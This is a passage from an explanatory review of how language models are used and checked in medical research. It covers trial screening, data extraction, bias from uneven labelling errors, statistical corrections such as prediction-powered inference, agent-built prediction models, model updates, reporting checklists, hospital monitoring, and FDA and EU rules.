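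A larger, randomised comparison also favoured AI screening. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes how researchers assigned 4,476 patients either to staff screening or to an AI tool whose positive results staff then checked. In the same amount of time, the AI group yielded 458 eligible patients and 35 enrolments, compared with 284 and 19 for staff alone. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity, but with 54 people enrolled, they could have detected only a very large difference.

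Which patients a screening tool misses affects the trial's external validity. If the tool works best on patients with thorough notes, the trial will enroll mostly people who see doctors often, and its result may not hold for other patients. The wording of the trial's criteria also affects how well a tool screens. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, three models found 83–92% of the suitable matches between patients and trials, but they disagreed with human reviewers more often when a criterion was long.

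The third job is screening papers for a systematic review, which collects every study on a question. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on the titles and abstracts for five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review and cut the reading by 62–97%. Qwen 2.5 kept 77–89%. A model that keeps 90% of 20 eligible studies loses two. The loss hardly matters if those two resemble the rest, but if the model tends to drop trials that found no effect, the review will overstate the treatment's benefit.

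Copying numbers out of the chosen papers seems harder than choosing the papers. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ChatGPT-4o correctly extracted 81.6% of background items, such as details of study design, but only 64.4% of outcome data. That model is old, but *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (2026) also found that the best commercial models it tested were prone to errors and omissions when extracting statistical results.

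People also make extraction errors. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a study of 201 reviews of side effects, which found at least one such error in 66.8% of the meta-analyses (the pooled calculations). That record is probably no worse than ChatGPT-4o's, because a single wrong number is enough for a meta-analysis to count toward the 66.8%. If a meta-analysis uses 20 numbers and a person has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$.

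### How uneven errors create a false result

Suppose a researcher compares the risk of a side effect with a new drug and with another drug, and the true risk is 10% with both. A model reads the patients' notes and reports no false cases, but it finds 90% of the real cases among patients on the new drug and 60% among patients on the other. This could happen if patients on the new drug had more follow-up visits, and so longer notes.

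| | New drug | Old drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Share of cases the model finds | 90% | 60% |
| Cases in the dataset | 90 | 60 |

The new drug seems to carry 1.5 times the risk, when the true ratio is 1. With no false positives, the general rule is

$$\text{apparent risk ratio} = \text{true risk ratio} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity in group 1}}{\text{sensitivity in group 2}}$$

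The 95% confidence interval in this example runs from 1.10 to 2.05. With 100,000 patients in each group, it would run from 1.45 to 1.55, and the researcher would be more confident in an answer that is still wrong.

Errors that are equally common in both groups usually distort the comparison less. If the true risks are 20% and 10%, and the model has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both groups, the dataset will show risks of 22% and 13.5%. The risk ratio shrinks from 2 to 1.63, but the group with the higher true risk still has the higher measured risk.

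Overall accuracy cannot distinguish these situations. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 health records for a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse events than an older one, then had three imaginary annotators label them. The effect is given in log-odds and, in the last column, as an odds ratio.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
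| None (the truth) | – | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of events with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of events with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 | 4.2 |

The two annotators with almost the same high accuracy err in opposite directions, and the second does more damage than the annotator who is wrong 15% of the time. The smoking histories from Veterans Affairs notes suggest that a real model could show the same pattern, because similar average scores hid different mistakes at different institutions.

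A model's errors can also depend on the outcome being studied. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label job advertisements as remote or not, and it tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs. Most of the jobs it labeled as remote were remote, so checking its precision (positive predictive value) did not reveal the problem, but the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. Similarly, if patients with sepsis die before anyone writes a full note, a model may miss them, making sepsis look less deadly than it is. Rereading only the charts the model flagged would not reveal this error. Farahat's remedy was to have a blinded checker review a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases.

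### Whether the choice of model or prompt changes the conclusion

Medical labels can depend heavily on which model assigns them. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with the smaller GPT-5.4 nano on the same 1,500 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. Each model chose the main reason for admission from 47 options. Switching models changed the answer in close to half of the notes, while rewording the prompt changed it in roughly one in eight.

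The two models' categorizations differ partly because the larger model is more specific. It put 26% of the notes into catch-all categories, while the small model put 44% there. Still, a study that counted admissions for heart failure, for example, could get quite different totals depending on which model it used.

Murin also asked for 17 yes-or-no facts, with "not documented" as a third option. Most of the disagreement between prompts was about whether a note denied something or just didn't mention it, and it largely disappeared when he merged those two answers. Researchers who only need to know whether a finding is present can therefore avoid much of this disagreement by not asking for the distinction. Murin had no reference standard, so his results do not show which model was right. He also compared labels rather than study results, and a study's conclusion could stay the same even if many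 labels changed, as long as the changes were spread evenly across its groups.

The clearest evidence that model-produced data can change a study's conclusions comes from outside medicine. Yang and Wang had eight language models rescore essays that people had scored in a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils. The effect was 0.44 with the human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. All the models' estimates were statistically significant, so the programme still worked, but the lowest was less than half the original. The model that agreed best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the original. In their second case, a study of Russian state television, results from some models confirmed that officials tended to get credit for good economic news, while results from others suggested that officials got blamed for bad news.

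*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Judged against the conclusions from human labels, the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for half. In most of these errors, the model's labels hid a real effect. The error rate is partly due to the significance threshold, because a little noise can make a result that is barely significant with human labels non-significant. Error rates approached 70% for results near the threshold.

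The wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, but a researcher who tried several models and a handful of wordings could find a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Prompt wording therefore adds little risk on average, but researchers can add a great deal by choosing among prompts after seeing the results. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

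It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to medicine, where whether a patient has a fracture is a question with a clearer answer than whether a manifesto is right-wing. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some reassurance, since it found that changing the prompt generally changed the labels more on texts where people also disagreed. But Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well people agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. Both findings can be true, because a model may make few errors on clear texts, and those few can still lead to a wrong conclusion if most of them fall in one of the groups being compared.

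### Correcting a measured proportion

If researchers know a model's sensitivity and specificity, they can often undo its errors. The share of patients whom the model flags is made up of true and false positives. With true prevalence $\pi$,

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives a correction that epidemiologists devised for screening tests:

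$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If 10% of patients have a disease and a model detects it with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the model flags $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 13.5\%$ of patients. Correcting for the model's error rates recovers the true prevalence, $(0.135 - 0.05)/0.85 = 10\%$.

Suppose the researcher moves to a hospital where the disease is just as common but the notes are sparser, and sensitivity drops to 75%. The model flags 12%. With the old sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives $(0.12 - 0.05)/0.85 = 8.2\%$. The model misses more cases at the second hospital, so the researcher would wrongly report that the disease is rarer there.

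Prevalence estimates for rare diseases are especially sensitive to small mistakes about specificity. If 1% of patients have a disease and the model's specificity is 96%, the model flags 4.9% of all patients. A researcher who corrects for the model's errors but believes the specificity is 95% will calculate a prevalence of −0.2%.

The same caution applies to comparisons between groups. In the example with two drugs, dividing each group's observed risk by its own sensitivity gives $9\%/0.9 = 10\%$ and $6\%/0.6 = 10\%$, and the false difference disappears. Dividing both by the average sensitivity of 75% gives 12% and 8%, and the ratio is still 1.5. A single accuracy figure for the whole dataset therefore cannot correct an error that differs between groups.

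### When the researcher never sees the checked records

Many researchers buy their data from companies that extract it with AI. These companies compare some of their output with human labels but pass on only the dataset and a few accuracy figures. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, worked out what else the buyer would need for a survival study. Such studies usually use the Cox model, which estimates how much a characteristic multiplies the rate of death or relapse. Drug regulators routinely see its results.

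For a single yes-or-no characteristic, such as smoking, the extra number is

$$B = P(\text{smoker} \mid \text{labelled smoker}) - P(\text{smoker} \mid \text{labelled non-smoker})$$

Dividing the estimated effect by $B$ approximately corrects for the labelling errors. If 90% of the people labelled as smokers smoke, and 10% of those labelled as non-smokers do, $B$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An estimated log hazard ratio of 0.40 then becomes 0.50, which raises the hazard ratio from 1.49 to 1.65.

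With several characteristics, $B$ becomes a table that also records how errors in one relate to the true values of another. The usual accuracy figures do not capture this relationship. Two systems might each miss 10% of smokers, one at random and the other mostly among patients on a new drug. Their sensitivity and precision could be identical, but with the second system, the drug's estimated effect would include some of the harm from smoking. Sondhi proposes that data companies report the full table and a measure of its uncertainty.

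Existing quality checks don't establish that data extracted by a language model will be reliable in every later analysis. Sondhi calls VALID, a framework for checking cancer data extracted this way, the most complete specification he knows of. It measures accuracy, looks for implausible values and repeats an analysis with human-extracted data. But matching survival curves from the two sets of data don't show that the model's data will be reliable when a buyer later runs a different analysis with six adjustments.

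The correction assumes that extraction errors are unrelated to the patient's outcome once the true characteristics are known. This assumption did not hold for the job advertisements, and it could easily fail when a model reads notes written after a relapse. The correction also works best when the extraction is already fairly accurate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach uses the human-checked records directly. Prediction-powered inference takes the average of the model's labels and adds the average error in a sample that people have checked. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for a mean:

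$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - \hat{Y}_j\right)$$

Suppose the model flags 13.5% of 10,000 unchecked notes. People check 400 more and find 18 false positives and four missed cases, so the human label minus the model's label averages $(4 - 18)/400 = -3.5\%$. Adding this to the model's rate gives an estimate of $13.5\% - 3.5\% = 10\%$. This method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

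The gain in precision is real but modest in this example.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 13.5% | ±0.7 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 10% | ±2.9 points |
| Both combined | 10% | ±2.4 points |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest confidence interval, but it excludes the true value. Combining them with the human labels makes the estimate from 400 checked notes about as precise as one from 615 checked notes alone. A more accurate model would increase the precision further, but a bad one can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, guards against this by giving the model's labels less weight when they carry little information.

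The checked sample has to represent the population under study, because its average error is used to estimate the error in all the unchecked records. If the 400 notes come from the first hospital in the earlier example and the 10,000 from the second, the calculation is $12\% - 3.5\% = 8.5\%$. The right answer is still 10%, because the model misses more cases at the second hospital and its true average error there is only −2 points. Drawing the checked notes at random from the 10,000 would have avoided the mistake. When the sample is not random but depends only on recorded facts, such as age or hospital, researchers can reweight it. Song and colleagues show that every method is biased, including human labels alone, when the sample depends on the missing answer itself, for instance because people skip charts with doubtful diagnoses.

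Researchers must also not use the checked records to build the model. Otherwise, its errors will be smaller on those records than on others, and the confidence interval will be too narrow. The same presumably applies if researchers use those records to refine a prompt.

Medical researchers already use the method. Song and colleagues cite work that used body-fat scans to correct obesity estimates based on body mass index, a study of multiple sclerosis that used retinal images, and analyses of Alzheimer's trials that used predictions of patients' cognitive decline. The calculations are the same when a language model supplies the predictions.

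When Baumann and colleagues tried two related correction methods, false positives fell to the expected rate, but false negatives rose by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. For a simple question about a common condition, a small hand-labeled sample may be the better choice.

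### How good the human check is

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, and those labels take a lot of work to produce. Clinicians interviewed for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) were unsure how they would know whether a model was accurate enough, and labelling a sample by hand was a major bottleneck. In *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records*, five oncologists labelled a random sample of 366 of the 7,756 breast cancer cases, but a senior colleague could review only 37 of the 366.

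The label may also rest on information the model never saw. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) tested models on stroke records, using reference labels that trained registry staff had taken from both written reports and structured tables. A model could therefore read a report correctly and still be marked wrong. To address this, the researchers scored the other models only on questions where Llama 3.3 had given a valid answer. This removed some unfair questions but may also have removed some fair ones that were hard.

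Data produced without a model can also contain errors. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) cites audits of routine data on people with HIV that found error rates as high as 56% for key variables. Replacing such data with a model's labels could make a study more accurate, even though the model makes mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to check a sample of both the routine data and the model's labels.

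### AI agents that build prediction models

Language models can now also do the analysis, as agents that inspect a dataset, write the code for a prediction model, test it and revise it without human help. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four such agents on 15 medical prediction tasks, running each task three times per agent. The agents were told which score to maximise but never saw the test patients' outcomes. All four ran on the language model Qwen3.8 Flash, and the two best, Codex and Autoresearch, beat a simple standard model on 14 of the 15 tasks.

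Five tasks tested the finished models on patients from another place or time. The table shows how much of the score remained, compared with a similar task without such a shift.

| Task | Simple model | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths, later years | 99% | 97–103% |
| Deaths in intensive care, new hospitals | 99% | 99–100% |
| Breast cancer recurrence or death, new group of patients | 100% | 85–99% |
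| Sepsis, new hospital | 52% | 41–63% |
| Sepsis, new hospital, with 500 of its patients in training | 65% | 34–67% |

The two tasks with hardly any loss are good evidence that some models transfer well, because each used the same test patients with and without the shift. The sepsis comparison is harder to interpret because the test without a shift covered patients from two hospitals, while the test with the shift covered only the second. If sepsis is harder to predict at the second hospital, even a model trained on patients from there would have scored lower. Codex and Autoresearch lost about as much as the simple model, or less, so the agents' methods were probably not the main cause of the loss.

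Agents checked performance by age or sex in only six of 168 valid experiments. In the four tasks about deaths in intensive care, every valid model did worst on the oldest third of patients. The simple models had a similar gap, so the agents had not created it, but a researcher who relied on an agent's own checks would rarely have learned about it.

Codex and Autoresearch also had about three times the calibration error of the simple models, mostly because some runs submitted a patient's rank as if it were a probability. A patient at the 90th percentile of risk would get a "90% risk" of an event that happens to one patient in ten. The scores these tasks used often depend only on ranking, which this mistake does not change. When Zhou and colleagues also asked for good calibration on a diabetes readmission task, the average calibration error fell from 0.172 to 0.016 and the ranking was no worse.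 Replacing Qwen with Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed Codex's score but reduced its calibration error from 0.086 to 0.029.

Agents might therefore check age groups more often if told to, though the study did not test this. Other faults are harder to prevent with an instruction. In eight of 79 valid survival analyses, the code mishandled patients whose follow-up had ended early, for example by counting them as dead. All eight still scored higher than the simple model, so a researcher would have had to read the code to notice the error.

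## Model updates, reporting standards, monitoring and law

A correction for a model's errors works only while the model keeps making the same errors. If researchers measure a model's sensitivity in March and the developer updates the model in April, the March figure may be wrong for records the model labels in May. Exam scores and clinical trial results also describe only the version that researchers tested.

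### Why a clinical result can expire

A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot and keep the chatbot's name. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of parents' questions about vitamin D, one name may refer to different models over time. For the same reason, *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* presents its results as a description of the chatbots during a defined period, not a permanent ranking.

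Freezing the model solves only part of the problem. When treatment guidelines change, a model with fixed weights may keep recommending the old treatment unless other software supplies the new guideline.

Because publication takes time, a newer model may be available by the time a study appears. Bosbach and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4.0 with human readers on 23 radiology reports and published their results in May 2026, but they used ChatGPT-5.2 to help edit the paper. They warn that a developer may change or withdraw a closed model without notice, which makes a study hard to repeat later.

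Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. In Bosbach's study, agreement was 0.94 across the model's ten runs and 0.75 among the ten human readers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the published figures imply that the model was right in five of its ten runs on one of the two cases of lipoma, a benign fatty tumour. If each case had been run once, the model's result on that case would have depended on chance.

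McKinney and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this variation. Evaluators can lower the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely word. Where the developer allows it, they can also fix the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices. Sending each case in a fresh session prevents earlier cases from influencing later ones. A hospital should still run some tests with the settings its staff will use, because scores obtained with settings that reduce variation may not apply to everyday use.

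Repeated runs show how stable a model's output is, but they add little information about new patients. The 460 ratings in Bosbach's study carried about as much information as 81 independent ratings, by the same formula that reduced the Stanford pilot's 384 discharges to about 87.

### A model withdrawn during a study

*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as doctors in simulated consultations, but the researchers lost access to one before they had finished testing it. The simulated patients' answers came from the hospital records of 437 real people. Each model asked one question at a time, up to a limit, then summarised the case, gave a diagnosis and planned treatment. An AI evaluator scored each of eight skills out of 5, deducting points for listed faults such as failing to ask about past illnesses. Clinicians checked the scoring process.

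The researchers then repeated the test on two other groups, of 119 and 67 patients. Claude 4.0 Sonnet was no longer accessible by then, so they could test only the other 11 models. Their ranking stayed largely the same, and GPT-5.5 came first in all three groups, with overall scores of 3.76, 3.71 and 3.75. Claude 4.0 Sonnet had been the best of the 12 at covering the patient's history, but the researchers could not check whether this held for other patients.

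GPT-5.5's overall score stayed almost the same despite large changes in its scores for individual skills. On the group of 67, whose records came from psychological counselling of inpatients, its score for covering the history fell from 2.48 to 1.44. Higher scores for medication safety and for handling unclear replies offset this fall.

The study also shows why researchers cannot assume that results from an older version of a model apply to a newer one. It tested two versions from each of four model families on the first group of patients.

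| Older and newer version | Overall | Covering the history | Handling unclear replies | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet, 4.6 Sonnet | 3.51, 3.51 | 3.02, 2.85 | 3.22, 2.61 | 2.63, 3.04 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | 3.69, 3.76 | 2.89, 2.48 | 2.75, 3.22 | 3.37, 3.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3, V4-Pro | 3.47, 3.63 | 2.08, 2.98 | 2.84, 2.76 | 2.73, 2.99 |
| Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | 3.36, 3.64 | 2.53, 2.77 | 3.29, 2.77 | 2.63, 2.87 |

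Diagnosis improved in all four model families, but the handling of unclear replies got worse in three. DeepSeek's drop is small enough to be due to chance. The two Claude versions have the same overall score, but a clinic that switched to the newer one would have got better diagnosis and worse follow-up of vague answers.

### When to rely on an old result and when to repeat it

An old result still applies if the same version is in use under similar conditions. It can also remain informative if it is mainly about people. For example, doctors' tendency to accept wrong advice probably did not disappear when newer models came out. Evaluators can also check new models for the faults found in old ones, although their frequency may differ.

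A hospital needs a new test when it relies on a claim of accuracy or safety and something behind that claim has changed, such as the model, the prompt or the kind of records. The cheapest test runs the old and new versions on the same $n$ cases. If $b$ answers change from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{c - b}{n}$$

Suppose that in 200 cases, 14 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. A clinician should still read the 14 new errors, because one missed heart attack matters more than several harmless mistakes.

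Researchers can also measure how quickly results go out of date. *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* tested three public chatbots on the same questions in 2025 and again in 2026, using a largely unchanged reference standard.

The value of a repeat test depends on its cases. McKinney and colleagues, who revised their advice in October 2026, warn against contamination from published case reports and public question sets, and against temporal leakage, in which the test includes information that would not yet exist when the model has to answer. For example, a sepsis test should not mention antibiotics that a doctor gave later. The first Epic sepsis model appeared to perform much better when its predictions could use such signs of treatment.

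McKinney and colleagues also advise testing at sites other than the one where developers built the system, and enrolling consecutive patients so that unclear cases are not left out. They recommend planning separate analyses by age, sex, race and ethnicity before testing. Such analyses need many patients. If a group makes up 5% of 400 cases, the test includes only 20 of its members, and an accuracy of 90% among them has a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points.

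### What TRIPOD-LLM and CHART ask researchers to report

Readers can judge whether a result still applies only if the article states what the researchers tested. Two checklists specify what to report. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items for medical studies that develop or test language models. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, which has 12 items for studies of chatbots that summarise evidence or give health advice.

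| | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and last date of training | Name, version and date of release or last update |
| Prompts | How researchers designed and chose them, and on what data | How they developed, who wrote them, and the prompts themselves |
| Data | Sources, and dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and testing | Where readers can get the study data, and all the chatbot's responses |
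| Time and setting | Date of use for closed models; dates and patient characteristics for each source of records | Day, city and country of the queries |
| Repeatability | Consistency of the output, and settings such as temperature and seed | Any test of whether responses were reproducible, and whether each prompt had its own chat session |

The dates help a reader judge whether the model could have seen the test questions in training. Researchers testing a closed model often cannot find out when its training ended, and TRIPOD-LLM then asks them to state that this information is unavailable.

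CHART's recommendation that researchers report every response is especially useful when a developer withdraws a model. Nobody can query the model again, but other researchers can still read the reported responses and score them by a different standard.

### How often studies report these details

Most studies have left out much of this information. Suh, Jeong and colleagues checked 246 radiology studies published between November 2022 and December 2024 (*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, 2026).

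| Detail | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Date of use | 35.8% |
| Exact version | 27.6% |
| Number of times they asked each question | 22.8% |

Reporting did not clearly improve after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online in July 2024. The share of studies that reported full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. But the review includes only five months after that date, and researchers had probably written most of those articles before they could use the checklist, so this is weak evidence that the checklist does not work.

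Other fields had similar reporting gaps. Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 early chatbot studies and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies. None gave its prompts in full, and only one referred to a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* reviewed 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that many omitted details of their prompts.

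McKinney and colleagues report that many journals now require a reporting checklist, which may raise these rates. But a complete report can still describe a bad study. Huo and colleagues stress that CHART is a guide to reporting, not a tool for judging quality.

### Capability-based monitoring

After a model passes its tests, the hospital still has to detect any decline in the model's performance. One model might write discharge summaries, draft clinic notes and prepare instructions for patients, all of which rely on its ability to summarise. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring, in which the hospital combines the errors from every use that depends on the same ability.

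Kellogg and colleagues argue that language models need different monitoring from older clinical models. A sepsis score learns one task from one group of patients, so hospitals expect it to perform worse as their patients change. A general language model was not trained for one clinical task or population, so hospitals cannot assume the same steady decline. They still expect its behavior to vary between populations, but not always predictably. Checking each use separately would also take too much work in a hospital with hundreds of uses.

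In their hypothetical example, a hospital's reviewers occasionally find missing information in each of three kinds of summary. No single kind has enough errors to show a pattern. When the hospital looks at the errors from all three together, it finds that the model omits information once the input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes all three by shortening the input.

To see how much combining the errors can help, suppose the usual error rate is 2% and the hospital checks 200 outputs from each use every month.

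| What happens | Errors expected | Errors found | Chance of at least this many if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate doubles, and the hospital looks at one use alone | 4 | 8 | 5% |
| The rate doubles in all three uses, and it combines them | 12 | 24 | 0.1% |
| The rate doubles in only one use, and it combines all three | 12 | 16 | 15% |

Combining the counts from different uses makes a shared fault obvious, but it can hide a fault that affects only one use. A hospital therefore also needs to keep a separate count for each use. Kellogg and colleagues also want individual monitoring for the riskiest uses, such as a model that recommends treatment with no human check.

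People cannot read every output, so under the proposal a second language model screens them often and staff review the cases it flags. Staff also have to test the screening model from time to time, and the test has to include unflagged cases, as Farahat's check of the job advertisements did.

The system also cannot detect errors in tools that the hospital does not know about, such as a prompt a doctor wrote for her own use. And finding a fault helps little if staff can no longer work without the model. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that clinicians regularly practise important tasks without AI, so that a hospital can switch a faulty model off. Their approach seems sensible, but they only propose it and do not report a trial.

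### When US law treats decision support as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a device. The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January, according to Innolitics' transcript of the text, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

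Software must meet four conditions to qualify for the exclusion.

- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's data or trusted clinical references.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for them, and so not rely primarily on the software.

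The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates decision-support products as devices if they fall outside the exclusion. The exclusion's fourth condition therefore makes a form of transparency part of the legal test. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its label state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

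These details would help a hospital judge external validity by letting it compare the stated population with its own patients. They are much less useful for understanding why a language model gave a particular answer. A doctor can check a guideline that the model cites, but the model's written reasons may omit whatever changed its answer. The condition also concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, so it does not require proof that doctors catch errors, and in experiments they often missed them.

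Previously, exempt software had to offer a list of options. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will also tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A single recommendation may be easier to use, but it gives a doctor no alternatives to compare.

Software for urgent decisions can still fail the test, because a doctor may have no time to review its reasoning. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical. It adds that the guidance does not specifically address AI and covers only tools for professionals. Software that gives clinical recommendations to patients or their carers generally counts as a device, according to the CITI Program, a training organisation.

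### The FDA on generative AI and drug evidence

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to assess the risk of medical devices that use generative AI, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper rates risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the effects of a wrong output would be. A tool that gives patients information would therefore face different demands from one that can order treatment.

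The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but recommends that the FDA refine it, and warns that a badly designed framework could delay useful products. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The discussion paper creates no new legal duties.

One dispute is over who should be responsible when a generative AI medical device fails. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers say it should be the developers, because they are best equipped to evaluate their products. Developers know when they change a model and can inspect its internal activity, but they cannot see how it performs on each hospital's patients, so local testing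 would still be necessary.

The FDA takes a similar approach to AI evidence about drugs. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks companies to define the question a model helps to answer and the role of the model's output. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. One of the draft's examples is a model used to decide which trial participants need monitoring in hospital after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. If nothing else informs that choice, the company needs strong evidence that the model is reliable. By the same reasoning, a model used to identify patients with a side effect needs more checking if people don't review its labels.

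### The EU AI Act's transparency duties

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A patient should therefore know that a chatbot is not a nurse, but will not learn from this how the chatbot reached its advice.

Article 13 goes further for high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Users must be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must state how accurate the system is and in what circumstances it may fail. Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has since moved to delay them to August 2028.

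### Oversight in stages

A regulator could also loosen oversight in stages as evidence builds. Suppose it lets an AI system prescribe creams for a mild skin condition without a doctor's visit, under these rules.

| Patients | Oversight |
|---|---|
| First 100 | A physician approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | A physician checks a weekly sample |

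The first stage offers the most protection, because a physician can stop a mistake before the patient gets the drug. If physicians find no unsafe prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same calculation as for Google's chatbot. If they find none among the first 500, the upper limit would be 0.6%.

The weekly samples are much less likely to reveal a rare problem quickly. If 1% of prescriptions were unsafe and a physician checked 20 a week, the physician would have an 82% chance of finding no unsafe prescriptions in a given week. An update would also weaken the earlier evidence. If the developer changed the model after the 500th patient, a physician would again have reason to approve the next 100 prescriptions in advance.
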